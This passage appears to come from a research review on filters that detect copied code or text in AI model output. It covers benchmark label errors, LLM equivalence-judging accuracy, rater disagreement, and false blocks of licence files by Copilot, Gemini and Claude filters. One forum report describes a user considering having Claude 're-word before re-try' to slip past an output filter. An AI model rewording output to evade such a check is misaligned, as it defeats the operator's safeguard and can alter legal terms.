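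    Files.copy(from, to);
}

void publish(Page page) {              // updates a web page
    String html = render(page);
    Files.copy(page.path(), page.backupPath());
    Files.writeString(page.path(), html);
    notifySubscribers(page);
}

void reportBug(String message) {       // sends a bug report
    Path folder = createFolder(message);
    Files.copy(LOG, folder.resolve("log.txt"));
    email(SUPPORT, zip(folder));
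}
```

All three methods copy a file, so a judge who considered only that could accept them all. The program would then label `publish` and `reportBug` as clones, although one updates a website and the other emails a technician. Few programmers would say these two methods do the same job.

Bellon and colleagues' definition of a semantic clone counts one piece of code as similar to another if the second does everything the first does. That could cover `copy` and `publish`, since copying a file is part of publishing the page, but not `publish` and `reportBug`, since neither includes the other.

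Pairs of the worst kind, in which both methods copy a file as part of a larger job, can easily outnumber the rest. If a quarter of the accepted methods only copied a file, about 6% of the pairs would join two of these simple methods, 38% would join a simple method to a larger one, and 56% would join two larger ones.

### How many of the pairs are wrong?

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked 406 pairs from the benchmark's least similar class, the weak Type 3 and Type 4 clones with text similarity below 0.5. They divided the class into groups and sampled from each. In the 2026 version of their paper, they estimate that 93.9% of the pairs in this class have the wrong label, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.5% to 96.2%.

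Judging whether two methods do similar jobs is partly a matter of opinion, and the judges did not always agree at first. If every initial disagreement is counted in the benchmark's favour, the estimated share of these pairs that were wrong falls to 84.4%.

Yu and colleagues report that the least similar class makes up 98.23% of the benchmark's clone pairs, compared with 0.46% for Type 1 and 0.06% for Type 2. So the errors are not confined to a few difficult cases that a designer could ignore.

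The benchmark's labels also change what a high score means. In the least similar class, a tool that perfectly identified methods that do similar jobs would report only about 6% of the pairs that the benchmark counts as clones. Even with no false positives, its F1 there would be about 0.12. A model that scores above 0.9 on this class must have learned something other than similar behaviour.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and concluded that the errors may affect the results of 128 of them. They still consider the benchmark valid for its intended purpose of testing tools that find clones of Types 1 to 3 by their text or syntax. A filter's designer could use it, for example, to check whether a tool finds renamed copies. The more similar classes make up under 1% of the benchmark's first version, but that is still about 45,000 of its six million pairs.

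### A model that looks mainly at names

Yu and colleagues had already found an easier way to guess the labels, using the names in the code. The makers of BigCloneBench searched for methods by keyword, so methods accepted for the same job tend to contain the same names. Methods that copy a file often use `FileInputStream` and `FileOutputStream`, while methods that perform a bubble sort use `i`, `j` and `temp`.

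To measure this, Yu and colleagues listed the 20 most frequent names for each of the 10 jobs in the first version and compared the lists. The average Jaccard similarity between two jobs was 0.038, so two lists typically had only one or two names in common. The average was 0.469, or about 13 names in common, for OJClone, a benchmark of students' solutions to C programming exercises, since students tend to call a loop variable `i` whatever the exercise.

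They then built a deliberately crude model called "undesirable-by-design". It takes the labels in a method's syntax tree, removes duplicates and ignores their order. The labels are mostly names, plus statement types such as loops. The model turns each label into a list of numbers, applies one simple transformation, and keeps the largest value in each position, which gives one list per method. It then compares two methods by the cosine similarity of their lists. It can detect that a method mentions `FileInputStream` and contains a loop, but not whether the method reads the file inside the loop.

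For comparison, Yu and colleagues tested three published models that also use the structure of the code, called ASTNN, TBCCD and FA. They made a second version of BigCloneBench, too, in which placeholders replace the names of types, variables and methods, while calls to existing libraries stay as they were. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | BigCloneBench | OJClone | Trained on original names, tested on placeholders | Trained on placeholders, tested on original names |
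|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude model | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| FA | 0.96 | Not tested | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The crude model did as well as ASTNN on BigCloneBench. It did much worse on OJClone, where it scored 0.70. That is still far better than flagging every pair as a clone, which would score about 0.13 because only 6.7% of the pairs are clones.

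The fourth column matters most for a filter because changing names is one of the easiest ways to disguise a copy. When names changed after training, ASTNN's recall fell from 0.94 to 0.63, so a filter built on that model would miss more than a third of the clones. An exact comparison that replaces all names with placeholders would still catch any copy that differed only in its names.

Training on placeholders is a partial remedy, as the last column shows. The three published models then scored nearly as well on the original names, so they can learn to rely less on names. Yu and colleagues accept that programmers who write code for the same job may well choose similar names, but they object that a model can get a high score on BigCloneBench without learning much else.

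However, Yu and colleagues treated the benchmark's labels as correct. Placeholders remove a misleading clue, but a model would still learn from pairs like `publish` and `reportBug` that two methods match if both copy a file, and the call to `Files.copy` would still be visible. A filter trained this way could flag unrelated programs that share one routine step, and those matches would count as correct in a test on other BigCloneBench pairs.

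OJClone has a different weakness. Yu and colleagues used 500 solutions to each of 15 exercises and divided the solutions at random between training and testing, so both sets would contain solutions to the same exercises. A model could score well by learning to recognise the 15 exercises and calling two solutions clones if they belong to the same one. That would not help a filter compare programs for tasks that were not in the model's training data. Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, found evidence of this problem in BigCloneBench. The F1 of CodeBERT, a language model for code, dropped when they tested it on code and functionalities not in its training data.

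### Pairs with more reliable labels

Newer benchmarks get their labels from the way the researchers make the pairs. One of these is EquiBench, which has 2,400 pairs in six categories, half of them equivalent and half not. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, describe how they used compilers and similar tools to rewrite programs without changing what they compute. (A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run.)

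One category contains randomly generated C programs, each paired with a copy from which dead code, meaning code that can never affect the result, has been removed. The non-equivalent pairs were made by removing code that does affect the result. Another category uses a superoptimiser, a program that searches for a faster sequence of processor instructions and then proves that it gives the same results. In one example, the original program counts the 1s in a binary number with a loop, and the superoptimiser's version counts them with a single special instruction. The two versions have little text in common, but the proof shows they are equivalent without relying on anyone's opinion.

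Li and colleagues tested 17 language models. Guessing would give 50% on average.

| How the equivalent programs differ | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables, Python | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Different algorithms, Python | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Different algorithms and renamed variables, Python | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Rewritten by a superoptimiser, processor instructions | 65.8% | 84.5% |
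| Reorganised for speed, graphics-processor code | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| Dead code removed, C | 47.9% | 68.8% |

The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores on graphics-processor code to the extensive restructuring. Length may also be a factor, because the programs in the two hardest categories average more than 400 lines, compared with 82 or fewer in the others.

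The average does not show which mistakes a model makes. On graphics-processor code, o3-mini correctly classified 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. A filter with that error pattern would let most heavily restructured copies through. The 90.5% may overstate the model's ability, because Li and colleagues made the non-equivalent pairs in this category from different programs, which a model might tell apart by their subject.

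A smaller test supports that suspicion. The model, o3-mini, had correctly judged two versions of a matrix multiplication to be equivalent. Li and colleagues then made two faulty versions by removing an instruction that makes parallel parts of the program wait for one another. Without it, one part can read data before another has finished writing it, and the result may be wrong. The model called both faulty versions equivalent to the original, and corrected itself only after a hint about the missing instructions.

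Even careful methods use several definitions of "equivalent." For graphics-processor code, Li and colleagues ignore rounding errors and require only the same mathematical result. For dead code, they require two programs to have the same internal state at every corresponding point during execution. Two programs could therefore pass the first rule and fail the second. Each model's prompt included the relevant definition, and a filter's designer would also have to choose one.

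### Programs written by different people

Code rewritten by a compiler may not resemble code written by people. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, built a benchmark called PolyHuman from contestants' C++, Java and Python solutions to 5,035 programming problems. Two solutions to the same problem count as equivalent if both passed all the contest's tests, and as non-equivalent if one passed and the other failed.

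Sun and colleagues tested nine models on 500 of the problems, along with pairs from older benchmarks. The strongest, OpenAI's o4-mini (released in 2025), scored 97% on SeqCoBench, where a program makes small changes to functions that average about eight lines. On EquiBench, it scored 91% for renamed variables and 82% for different algorithms. A designer who looked only at SeqCoBench would have expected far fewer mistakes than the model made on independently written code.

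The PolyHuman results for pairs in the same language show how differently the models fail:

| Model | Equivalent pairs judged correctly | Non-equivalent pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80–84% | 83–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59–66% | 91–94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 4–7% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2–3% |

Mistral 7B labeled nearly every pair equivalent, so its accuracy on the balanced EquiBench pairs was 51%, which could look like random guessing. As a filter, it would flag almost everything. GPT-OSS-20B, which an operator could run on its own computers, would miss more than a third of the equivalent pairs in each language.

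Sun and colleagues also found that o4-mini was more likely to accept a faulty program as equivalent when the problem was harder, and that its answers could change between runs with identical settings. They compared its reasoning with that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash on 81 cases that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong. Some failures came from missing knowledge and others from settling on an answer too early. Sun and colleagues chose these cases because o4-mini failed on them, so the comparison can't show how accurate the two newer models are overall. The scores for o3-mini and o4-mini also don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

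PolyHuman's labels also have flaws. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), which introduces another benchmark, CETBench, points out that passing a set of tests shows only that two programs agree on those inputs. Sun and colleagues also count a solution as failed even if its only fault was running out of time or memory. They therefore label a slow program that would eventually give all the right answers "non-equivalent" to a fast one, although a filter that compared results should treat them as the same.

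The prompts in EquiBench and PolyHuman also help the models by including a description of the contest problem that both programs are supposed to solve. A filter that checks code from a chat would rarely have such a description for both programs. CETBench leaves the description out, and its results suggest that simple changes to the code can easily lead a model to the wrong judgement.

Equivalent pairs would also be much rarer for a filter than in a benchmark, so even a low error rate would produce many wrong matches. On Python pairs, o4-mini recognised 80% of the equivalent ones and wrongly accepted 7% of the others. Suppose a provenance filter first picks the 100 most similar programs from its collection, and only one of them is equivalent to the output. At those rates, the model would flag about seven of the other 99, so roughly nine in ten of its matches would be wrong. The true rate would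 depend on the candidates. PolyHuman's non-equivalent pairs are attempts at the same problem, which are probably harder to tell apart than two programs that only use similar words.

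## Do people agree about what counts as a copy?

Most methods in BigCloneBench had only one judge. Adding more would help with its labelling errors only if people who look carefully tend to reach the same answer. Researchers have checked this several times and found that agreement about code clones is often poor, even among people who study them professionally.

### Eight experts and twenty candidates

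*Subjectivity in Clone Judgment* (Kapser, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) describes a 2006 seminar in Germany where eight specialists in code clones judged the same 20 pairs of code fragments. A clone detector had picked the pairs from the source code of PostgreSQL, a database program. Each expert used their own definition of a clone, answered yes or no, and did not discuss the pairs until everyone had finished.

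At least seven of the eight experts agreed on 10 of the 20 pairs, and at least six agreed on 13. They split 5 to 3 or 4 to 4 on the other seven, so a filter's result for any of those pairs would contradict at least three experts.

When the experts compared notes, they found that they had all noticed the same features but drawn different conclusions from them. Some gave "the code is idiomatic" as a reason for calling two fragments clones, and others gave it as a reason not to. An idiom is the usual way of writing a common step, like the line that starts a React web page. Presumably some experts counted idioms because the two fragments were alike, and others dismissed them because any competent programmer would write the same thing. Albert Ziegler also dismissed idioms when he sorted Copilot's suggestions.

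Some of the other reasons had little to do with the text. Experts asked themselves whether they would have copied and pasted the code, or whether the two fragments could be merged. One reason for rejecting a pair was that the code was boring. A similarity score can't reflect most of these reasons.

The study was small, and Kapser and colleagues warn that requiring a yes or no answer may exaggerate the disagreement. They also wonder whether the word "clone" contributed to the disagreement, because it suggests copying. Asking about "similar" or "redundant" code might have produced different answers.

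### Giving everyone the same definition

One way to try to reduce disagreement is to give all the judges the same definition. Charpentier, Falleri and colleagues did this in *An Empirical Assessment of Bellon's Clone Benchmark* (2015). They asked 18 students to judge 1,080 clones from Stefan Bellon's reference set, with two students applying Bellon's definition to each clone. The students did not know that Bellon had accepted all of these clones.

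Both students accepted 553 of the clones (51%) and both rejected 126 (12%). They disagreed about the other 401. Yet 72% of the students said the definition was precise enough, so many of them must have read it differently without realising.

Both students rejected a pair of PostgreSQL functions. Each function creates an empty record, copies the name if there is one, copies some other fields and returns the result, but the two handle different kinds of record. A programmer may well have written one by copying the other, but the students had no way to know. Both students accepted a pair of fragments that pass options to two Java compilers, with `-g` in one and `/g` in the other.

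Type 1 clones caused the least disagreement, and clone size made almost no difference. Charpentier and colleagues recommend getting more than one opinion on Type 2 and Type 3 clones. A tool that found exactly Bellon's clones in this sample would have perfect precision by Bellon's labels, but its precision would be only 0.51 if both students also had to judge each one a clone.

When two students disagree, a filter's verdict can match only one of them, so no filter could agree with the students' individual answers more than 81% of the time.

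Some of the students' agreement would have happened by chance. A common way to correct for that is a score called kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if they answered at random but said yes as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The students accepted about 70% of the clones they saw, so random answers would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. They actually agreed 63% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.12. Kappa is low partly because Bellon had already thrown out the pairs that were easiest to reject.

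### Asking the people who wrote the code

The students may just not have known the programs well enough. *Raters' Reliability in Clone Benchmarks Construction* (Charpentier, Falleri and colleagues, 2017) compared outsiders with people who had written the code, using two Java projects: FastR, which runs programs in the statistical language R, and GumTree, which compares versions of a program.

The raters were four of the researchers. One was a main developer of FastR and another maintained GumTree, so each of these two was the expert on one project and an outsider on the other. All four judged whether each of 534 Type 2 and Type 3 clones was useful for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) or for co-evolution (changing related pieces of code together). They could also answer "unknown".

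A fifth researcher had left repeats of some clones in the list without telling the raters. On 59 repeats from GumTree, the expert changed one answer (1.7%), and the three outsiders changed 3, 7 and 11 answers (5.1%, 11.9% and 18.6%). A filter tuned to one outsider's labels would be tuned to judgments that the outsider did not always repeat.

The outsiders also disagreed with one another. Their kappa was −0.12 for FastR and −0.05 for GumTree, which means they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. This can happen when some people are much stricter than others, and on FastR one outsider accepted far more clones than the other two.

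Agreement between the expert and a single outsider ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 for FastR and from 0.13 to 0.42 for GumTree. A majority vote of the outsiders scored 0.25 and 0.44, only slightly better than the best outsider on each project. The vote is still useful because nobody knows beforehand which outsider will be the best.

The raters in this study knew the purpose of the exercise but still disagreed, and their discussion afterwards suggests why. Some would refactor to remove a single duplicated line, while others would do so only for a significant amount of code. The question also combined refactoring with co-evolution, which they found harder to judge because it takes a deeper knowledge of the program. They also struggled with matches that started in one function and ended in another, which a filter that compares runs of tokens can easily produce.

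Four researchers judging two projects from their own group are a narrow sample. But they were experienced Java programmers who knew the research on clones, and a company would probably not find better-informed outsiders to label matches.

### Studies with better agreement

*Exploring Code Clones in Programmable Logic Controller Software* (Thaller, Ramler and colleagues, 2017) reports much more consistent ratings. Three software engineers, with 11 years of experience on average, rated 480 clones from software that controls metal-processing machines. The researchers first explained what each question meant. They used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", because earlier research had found that people often disagree when they must answer yes or no.

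Thaller and colleagues measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the clones rather than the raters. The score was 0.80 for whether a clone was worth refactoring and 0.96 for whether it mainly contained definitions and starting values. It was only 0.51 for whether the code matched only because of punctuation, such as a row of closing brackets, and they dropped that question from their analysis.

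These scores are not comparable with the kappas above. They measure the reliability of the average of three ratings, and the same data give about 0.57 for a single engineer's rating on refactoring. The version of the score used here also ignores constant differences in strictness. Two engineers would count as perfectly consistent if one always answered a point lower than the other, although a filter with a fixed threshold would treat their ratings differently. The code may also have been easier to judge, because the manufacturer had deliberately copied large parts of it to support different machines and the sample included exact copies, which the 2017 study of FastR and GumTree left out.

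In *Unveiling the potential of large language models*, Roy, Alam and colleagues (2023) took functions that GPT-3 had rewritten and removed the rewrites that still looked much like the originals. Six trained undergraduates, in teams of two, then judged whether each of 10,621 rewrites would give the same output as the original for the same input, a question that has a right answer. The teams' kappas were 0.70, 0.73 and 0.77, conventionally considered substantial agreement.

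It can be hard to tell whether two functions do the same thing, even though the question has a right answer. In one example, the original function and GPT-3's version both calculate a person's age from a date of birth. The original has a special rule for people born on February 29, who have no birthday in most years, while GPT-3's version just compares the month and day with today's. The two functions always give the same age, but a reader might suspect that GPT-3's version fails for those people until they work through the dates.

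The teams left 1,477 rewrites, about 14%, undecided or in dispute. Roy and colleagues shuffled these and handed them out again, and the kappas fell to between 0.52 and 0.58 (moderate agreement). Some drop was to be expected because the easy cases were gone. Three postdoctoral researchers settled the remaining cases by discussion. Agreement was a little lower when GPT-3 had translated the function into another programming language, with kappas of 0.59 to 0.73 in the first round and 0.48 to 0.60 in the second.

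High agreement doesn't prove that the students were right. Two people comparing the postage function `fee` with its rounded version could both overlook the weights between 9.5 and 10 kilograms. Running the code could reveal that mistake, but no test can show whether a boring idiom is a clone.

### Does a precise question explain the difference?

| Study | What the raters had to decide | Agreement |
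|---|---|---|
| Kapser and colleagues | Is this a clone, by your own definition? | At least 7 of 8 experts agreed on 50% of pairs |
| Charpentier and colleagues, 2015 | Is this a clone, by Bellon's definition? | Two students agreed on 63% of pairs |
| Charpentier and colleagues, 2017 | Is this clone useful for refactoring or co-evolution? | Kappa of −0.12 and −0.05 among outsiders |
| Thaller and colleagues | How relevant is this clone for refactoring, from 1 to 5? | Reliability of 0.80 for the average of three engineers |
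| Roy and colleagues | Do both functions give the same output for the same input? | Kappa of 0.70 to 0.77, then 0.52 to 0.58 on the harder cases |

The question probably explains part of the difference, because "the same output" leaves much less to personal taste than "useful" does. Two earlier studies, which Charpentier and colleagues summarise in their 2017 paper, also suggest that the question matters. In 2003, Walenstein and colleagues found that agreement among researchers depended strongly on the question and on the program. In 2009, Mende and colleagues gave nine raters a concrete scenario for deciding whether two functions were similar, and found reasonable agreement.

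It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the engineers in the machine-control study and the raters of FastR and GumTree both had refactoring in mind, with very different results. The five studies in the table also used different code, raters and measures of agreement, and none asked the same people two differently worded questions about the same clones. An operator who wants to know how much the wording matters for a particular filter would have to run that test.

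A precise question can also be the wrong one for a provenance filter, since equivalent functions are not always copies.

### Facts about how a work was made

Being told that one work was copied from another can also make people judge the two as more similar. Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Judging Similarity*, showed 152 people eight pairs of images and asked them to rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7. They told half of the participants that the second artist had copied the first, and the other half that the second artist had not known about the earlier work. They told everyone to base their answers only on the works themselves. The average rating was 4.61 in the group told about copying and 4.28 in the other group.

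The difference was a third of a point, and it varied a lot between images. The group that heard about copying rated two pairs of rugs 0.57 and 0.69 points higher, which accounted for much of the difference. Ratings for a pair based on the painting *American Gothic* barely differed.

In a second experiment, all the participants knew that one photograph was a copy of another. Some read that the original photographer had spent two months preparing the shot, and others read that it had taken ten minutes. The first group gave an average similarity rating of 7.2 out of 10, and the second gave 6.7. Information about lost sales made no difference, but that comparison had fewer participants and could have missed a small effect.

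Balganesh and colleagues suggest that people who expect a copy may look harder for similarities, or that they may disapprove of copying and want to hold the copier responsible. The second explanation fits the photograph experiment better, because everyone in it already knew about the copying. People have a similar problem when they judge music. Balganesh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jamie Lund in which people who had to compare two compositions could not ignore differences between the recordings.

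This affects how researchers set thresholds. Ippolito and colleagues chose their BLEU threshold by reading examples. They knew that the prompts came from the model's training data, so they may have seen more similarity than a reader who did not know this. The original author of a work is well placed to recognise its distinctive details, but could be influenced even more, because they know how long it took to make.

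### When people know that AI made the work

Researchers have rarely asked programmers or writers whether an AI system's output is a copy of a particular work. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public compare pictures.

Avery and Schuster, in *AI Artists on the Stand*, asked 397 people in the United States about a fictional painter who sues a company over an image in its advertisements. In one version, the company hired a human designer and told the designer to work in the painter's style. In the other, it gave the same instruction to an AI image generator. The pictures were identical in both.

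Participants who read about AI were more inclined to call the two pictures "substantially similar", the phrase US courts use, than those who read about a human designer (an average of 3.32 against 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 6). The AI group was also more willing to find that the company had infringed copyright (3.20 against 2.35). A repeat of the experiment a few months later, with a small business instead of a large company, had similar results.

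When the researchers asked simply how much the two pictures resembled each other, the averages were much closer, at 4.10 for AI and 3.81 for the human designer, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People seem to have seen roughly the same resemblance in both cases but judged it more harshly when the question carried legal consequences. Before answering the question about substantial similarity, they read that a painter's style is not protected and that there is no infringement without substantial similarity.

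Lee and Moshirnia (2024), in *The AI Penalty*, found the same tendency in a simulated lawsuit. When the researchers described a picture as AI-generated, people were more likely to decide that it infringed copyright and less likely to accept it as a fair use of the original.

These experiments tested members of the public with pictures, and attitudes to AI may have changed since 2023. Programmers comparing code could react differently. But if the tendency holds for them too, a threshold based on how people judge one another's copying would seem too lenient to many people judging a model's output. The operator would have to decide whether to adopt the stricter view in the filter or treat it as a bias.

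### What a filter can be calibrated to

An operator can't set a filter's threshold to match "human judgement" in general, because people's answers depend on the question, and people often disagree about the same question. The operator can match the filter to people's answers to one question chosen for the filter's purpose. If the aim is to respect licences, raters could decide whether a piece of code contains enough of a particular file to need its author's notice. If the aim is to stop known malicious programs, raters could decide whether the output would do the same damage as one of those programs.

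When raters are judging only resemblance, they should not know which outputs the operator suspects of being copies, or whether a person or a model wrote them. The operator should ask about credit separately, since raters may need to know where the code came from to answer. Several people should judge each pair, and some pairs should appear twice, so that the operator can tell how much raters disagree and how often they change their minds.

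The operator could also use the amount of disagreement among raters to decide what the filter does. If nearly all the raters call an output a copy, the operator has good grounds to block similar outputs. If the raters are evenly split, it may be better to show the user the source and let them decide.

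## What would a stricter filter block by mistake?

To catch more disguised copies, an operator can make a filter ignore more differences, accept shorter matches or lower its threshold. Each change also makes the filter match more work that nobody copied, much of it standard material that thousands of people have written or reused.

### Standard code and short phrases

Making a filter ignore names widens its rule only a little, but it already produces many new matches. *SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 million public source files in ten languages. Its program removes the names and fixed values from the syntax tree of each function, method or class, then reduces the rest to a short fingerprint called a shape. For example, a function that only returns an object's width has the same shape as one that only returns its height.

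Excluding very small pieces of code, 33.8% of the Java pieces in the collection had a shape that occurred more than 100 times, compared with 24.9% for PHP and 4.4% for C. Most of the repeated code consisted of constructors, which set up a new object, and accessors, which read or change a stored value. A filter that ignored names and checked against this collection would find over a hundred matches for each of about a third of these Java pieces.

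In a smaller sample of Python and JavaScript files, 27% of the code with these common shapes was identical character for character. Ignoring names and values therefore makes nearly four times as much of it match. Pennino and colleagues read 60 of the pairs that were not identical, and all 60 were boilerplate, the routine code that many programs need.

Simple algorithms also match easily. Pennino and colleagues compared the reference solutions to 496 basic Python exercises with a collection of public code, and 227 (46%) had the same structure as something in it. They checked 50 of these by hand and found that 39 matched code for the same task, while the rest were generic one-line functions. These matches were useful to the researchers, who were looking for test answers that a model might have seen in training, but a provenance filter with the same rule could flag a student's own correct answer.

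In prose, the minimum match length matters most. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticises a study which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The study counted every run of five or more words that an output shared with the book. In Cooper's invented example, a passage about a man rinsing a kettle matches a novel because both contain the words "two cups on the table". The study generated about 100 times as much text as the book contained, which gave such coincidences many chances to occur.

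Cooper says the usual minimum for evidence of memorisation is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Some of the study's matches were hundreds of words long, and Cooper accepts those as genuine. But the study had no control experiment to show how many of the short matches were coincidences, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorisation.

A match with a licence text is too long to be a coincidence, but people are supposed to copy licences. Programmers who release code under the GNU General Public License, for example, include the whole text with their code.

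### Complaints about blocked answers

Users of several AI products have complained about blocks on this kind of material. In *Response got filtered when tried to change a pom.xml*, showpune (2024) reported a problem with Copilot while editing a Java project's settings file. The report carries a label for responses blocked because they matched public code. The usual opening tag of a `pom.xml` file is about 200 characters long and the same in every project, which could be enough to trigger a filter that looks for 150 matching characters. Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilots Obtuse Responsible AI Refusal* (2024) describes a complaint in another thread about continual messages that "the response matched public code so it was blocked".

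Some requests have few possible answers. In *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, a discussion of older Gemini models, one user says Gemini stopped when asked to count from 1 to 100 in words or to list 30 cities. Another asked for a PHP function that creates a table of users with a name, password and email address. A third wanted Gemini to sort information from job descriptions and estimated that about 95% of these requests failed, because parts of the descriptions were also on the web.

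Other users had supplied the text themselves. Daniel, in *finishReason*, describes a legal assistant that summarises contracts, leases and police reports uploaded by its users. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly stopped partway through its answers, in one case after 347 tokens. Leases and contracts contain many standard clauses, so a match with text on the web is unsurprising. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a team extracting text from documents had permission to use them and said so in the prompt, but Gemini still stopped. For some of the documents, it gave a link to the same text on the web.

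A filter that only compares the output with a collection cannot account for permission, because permission is not visible in the text. It also cannot distinguish a passage the model remembered from one it repeated from the prompt. Cooper makes the same point about research on memorisation. A chatbot that repeats the first line of a Harry Potter novel after the user has typed it is only following instructions.

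Users of Anthropic's Claude have reported that a content filter blocked standard software licences. In *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, mccoyb describes getting the message "Output blocked by content filtering policy" when Claude's coding assistant tried to write the licence file. The assistant succeeded when mccoyb pasted the whole licence into the prompt. In *Claude claims the AGPLv3 license violates it's content policy*, freedomben reports the same message on three projects with the related AGPLv3 licence.

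In *How to turn this off?*, Chris_Drake reported similar trouble using Claude in a January 2026 version of the code editor Cursor, and gave a licence file as an example. Chris_Drake considered having the editor automatically tell Claude to "re-word before re-try". That might get past the filter, but a reworded licence could have different legal terms.

According to Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, these blocks generally come from efforts to stop people using Claude to reproduce existing material. Anthropic acknowledges that the blocks also affect users who aren't trying to do that.

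These complaints do not show how often such blocks happen, because people who got their licence file without trouble had no reason to post about it.

### When copies are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly wrong flags if few outputs are copies. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 outputs with a judge that catches 68% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. These are the rates of the best language-model judge that Meeus and colleagues tested, treating equivalent functions as copies. The number of correct flags depends on how many copies there are:

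| Assumed share of copies | Copies flagged | Other outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 680 | 90 | 88% |
| 1% | 68 | 99 | 41% |
| 0.3% | 20 | 100 | 17% |

The shares in the first column are assumptions, since the real share in ordinary use is unknown and probably varies from one product to another. If p is the share of copies, r the share of copies that the judge catches and f the false positive rate, then

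share of flags that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If copies made up 1% of what the judge checked and it still caught 68% of them, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.08% for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

A stricter setting usually increases the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold so that the judge catches 80% of copies but wrongly flags 3% of other outputs. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are copies, the judge would catch 12 more copies than before but wrongly flag 198 more outputs, and only 21% of its flags would be right.

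The figures also apply only if the filter compares each output with a single existing work. If it compared each output with 100 works, and each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false match, about 63% of original outputs would match at least one of them. Real comparisons are not independent, because boilerplate that matches one file probably matches others. Still, an operator should measure false positives per output, since the error rate for single pairs can greatly understate how many original outputs the filter would block.

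### A police cartoon in the wrong bank

One of the best documented mistakes by a matching filter happened on Facebook. In September 2020, during widespread protests after a police killing, a user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" (baton and kick). Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the cartoon sixteen months later.

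The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains what went wrong. The board reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. Meta keeps "banks" of image hashes, and its systems can automatically remove any picture that matches one. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank, but that safeguard evidently failed.

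Many other people had posted the cartoon, and Meta removed their copies too. Users appealed against 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals. The user in this case appealed and lost, because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, the one against violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

The cartoon stayed in the bank even after the successful appeals. They set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later, nobody had reviewed the image. Meta acted only after the Oversight Board took up the case, and then reversed all the remaining removals. Meta barred the board from disclosing the total number. The 98% is therefore the success rate of people who appealed, and doesn't measure the error rate of the bank as a whole.

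A better similarity measure would not have helped, because the pictures were the same. The error was in the reference collection, and the filter repeated it every time somebody posted the cartoon.

Even a correct entry can cause mistakes, because the same picture can mean different things in different contexts. Meta's policy at the time banned praise and support for dangerous organisations. A gang's emblem could break that rule in a recruiting post but be harmless in a news report about the gang's crimes, and the two copies would have the same hash. The Oversight Board's charter allows for this by requiring Meta, after a decision on one post, to consider whether it can apply the decision to "identical content with parallel context". A person or another system has to judge the context, since a hash can only match the content.

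Similarly, whether an exact copy of a function complies with its licence may depend on whether the project kept the author's notice.

### A quick search followed by a careful check

One way to reduce false positives is to search the whole collection with a fast method, then check the results with a slower, more accurate one. In one test of their search tool, Pennino and colleagues looked for PHP files that fetch web pages inside a loop. An index of small pieces of syntax narrowed 3.9 million files to 6,355, and a second program parsed these and confirmed 523. The search took 28.5 seconds, while parsing every PHP file would have taken about half an hour at the reported speed.

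Without the second step, about 11 in 12 results would have been wrong. The first step doesn't lose any real matches, because a file can't contain the whole pattern without containing its pieces.

If a filter for copied logic starts by comparing text, it will miss copies that share little text with the original, because the second step only checks what the first step finds. For example, if the first step found 80% of copies and the second recognised 68% of those, the filter would catch only 54%. The first step therefore has to pass on more possible matches, which leaves the second with more to check.

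The second step could also run the code. In the example with 1% copies, the judge flags 167 of the 10,000 outputs. At Meeus and colleagues' average of two minutes per Python function, testing those would take about five and a half hours of computing, compared with two weeks for all 10,000. Two minutes per function is too slow for a live chat, but it could work for a company that checks its code before a release. Testing would clear functions that behave differently from the original, but it would still flag independently written ones that behave the same.

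### Ignoring common material

A filter that ignored anything appearing in many places would avoid many false positives from accessors, licence texts and beginners' exercises, but it would also miss many real copies, because models tend to memorise text that appears often in their training data. Ignoring anything found in more than a hundred files would have missed 85% of the recitations in GitHub's 2021 study of Copilot. Code that appears in many places can also have an author who is entitled to credit.

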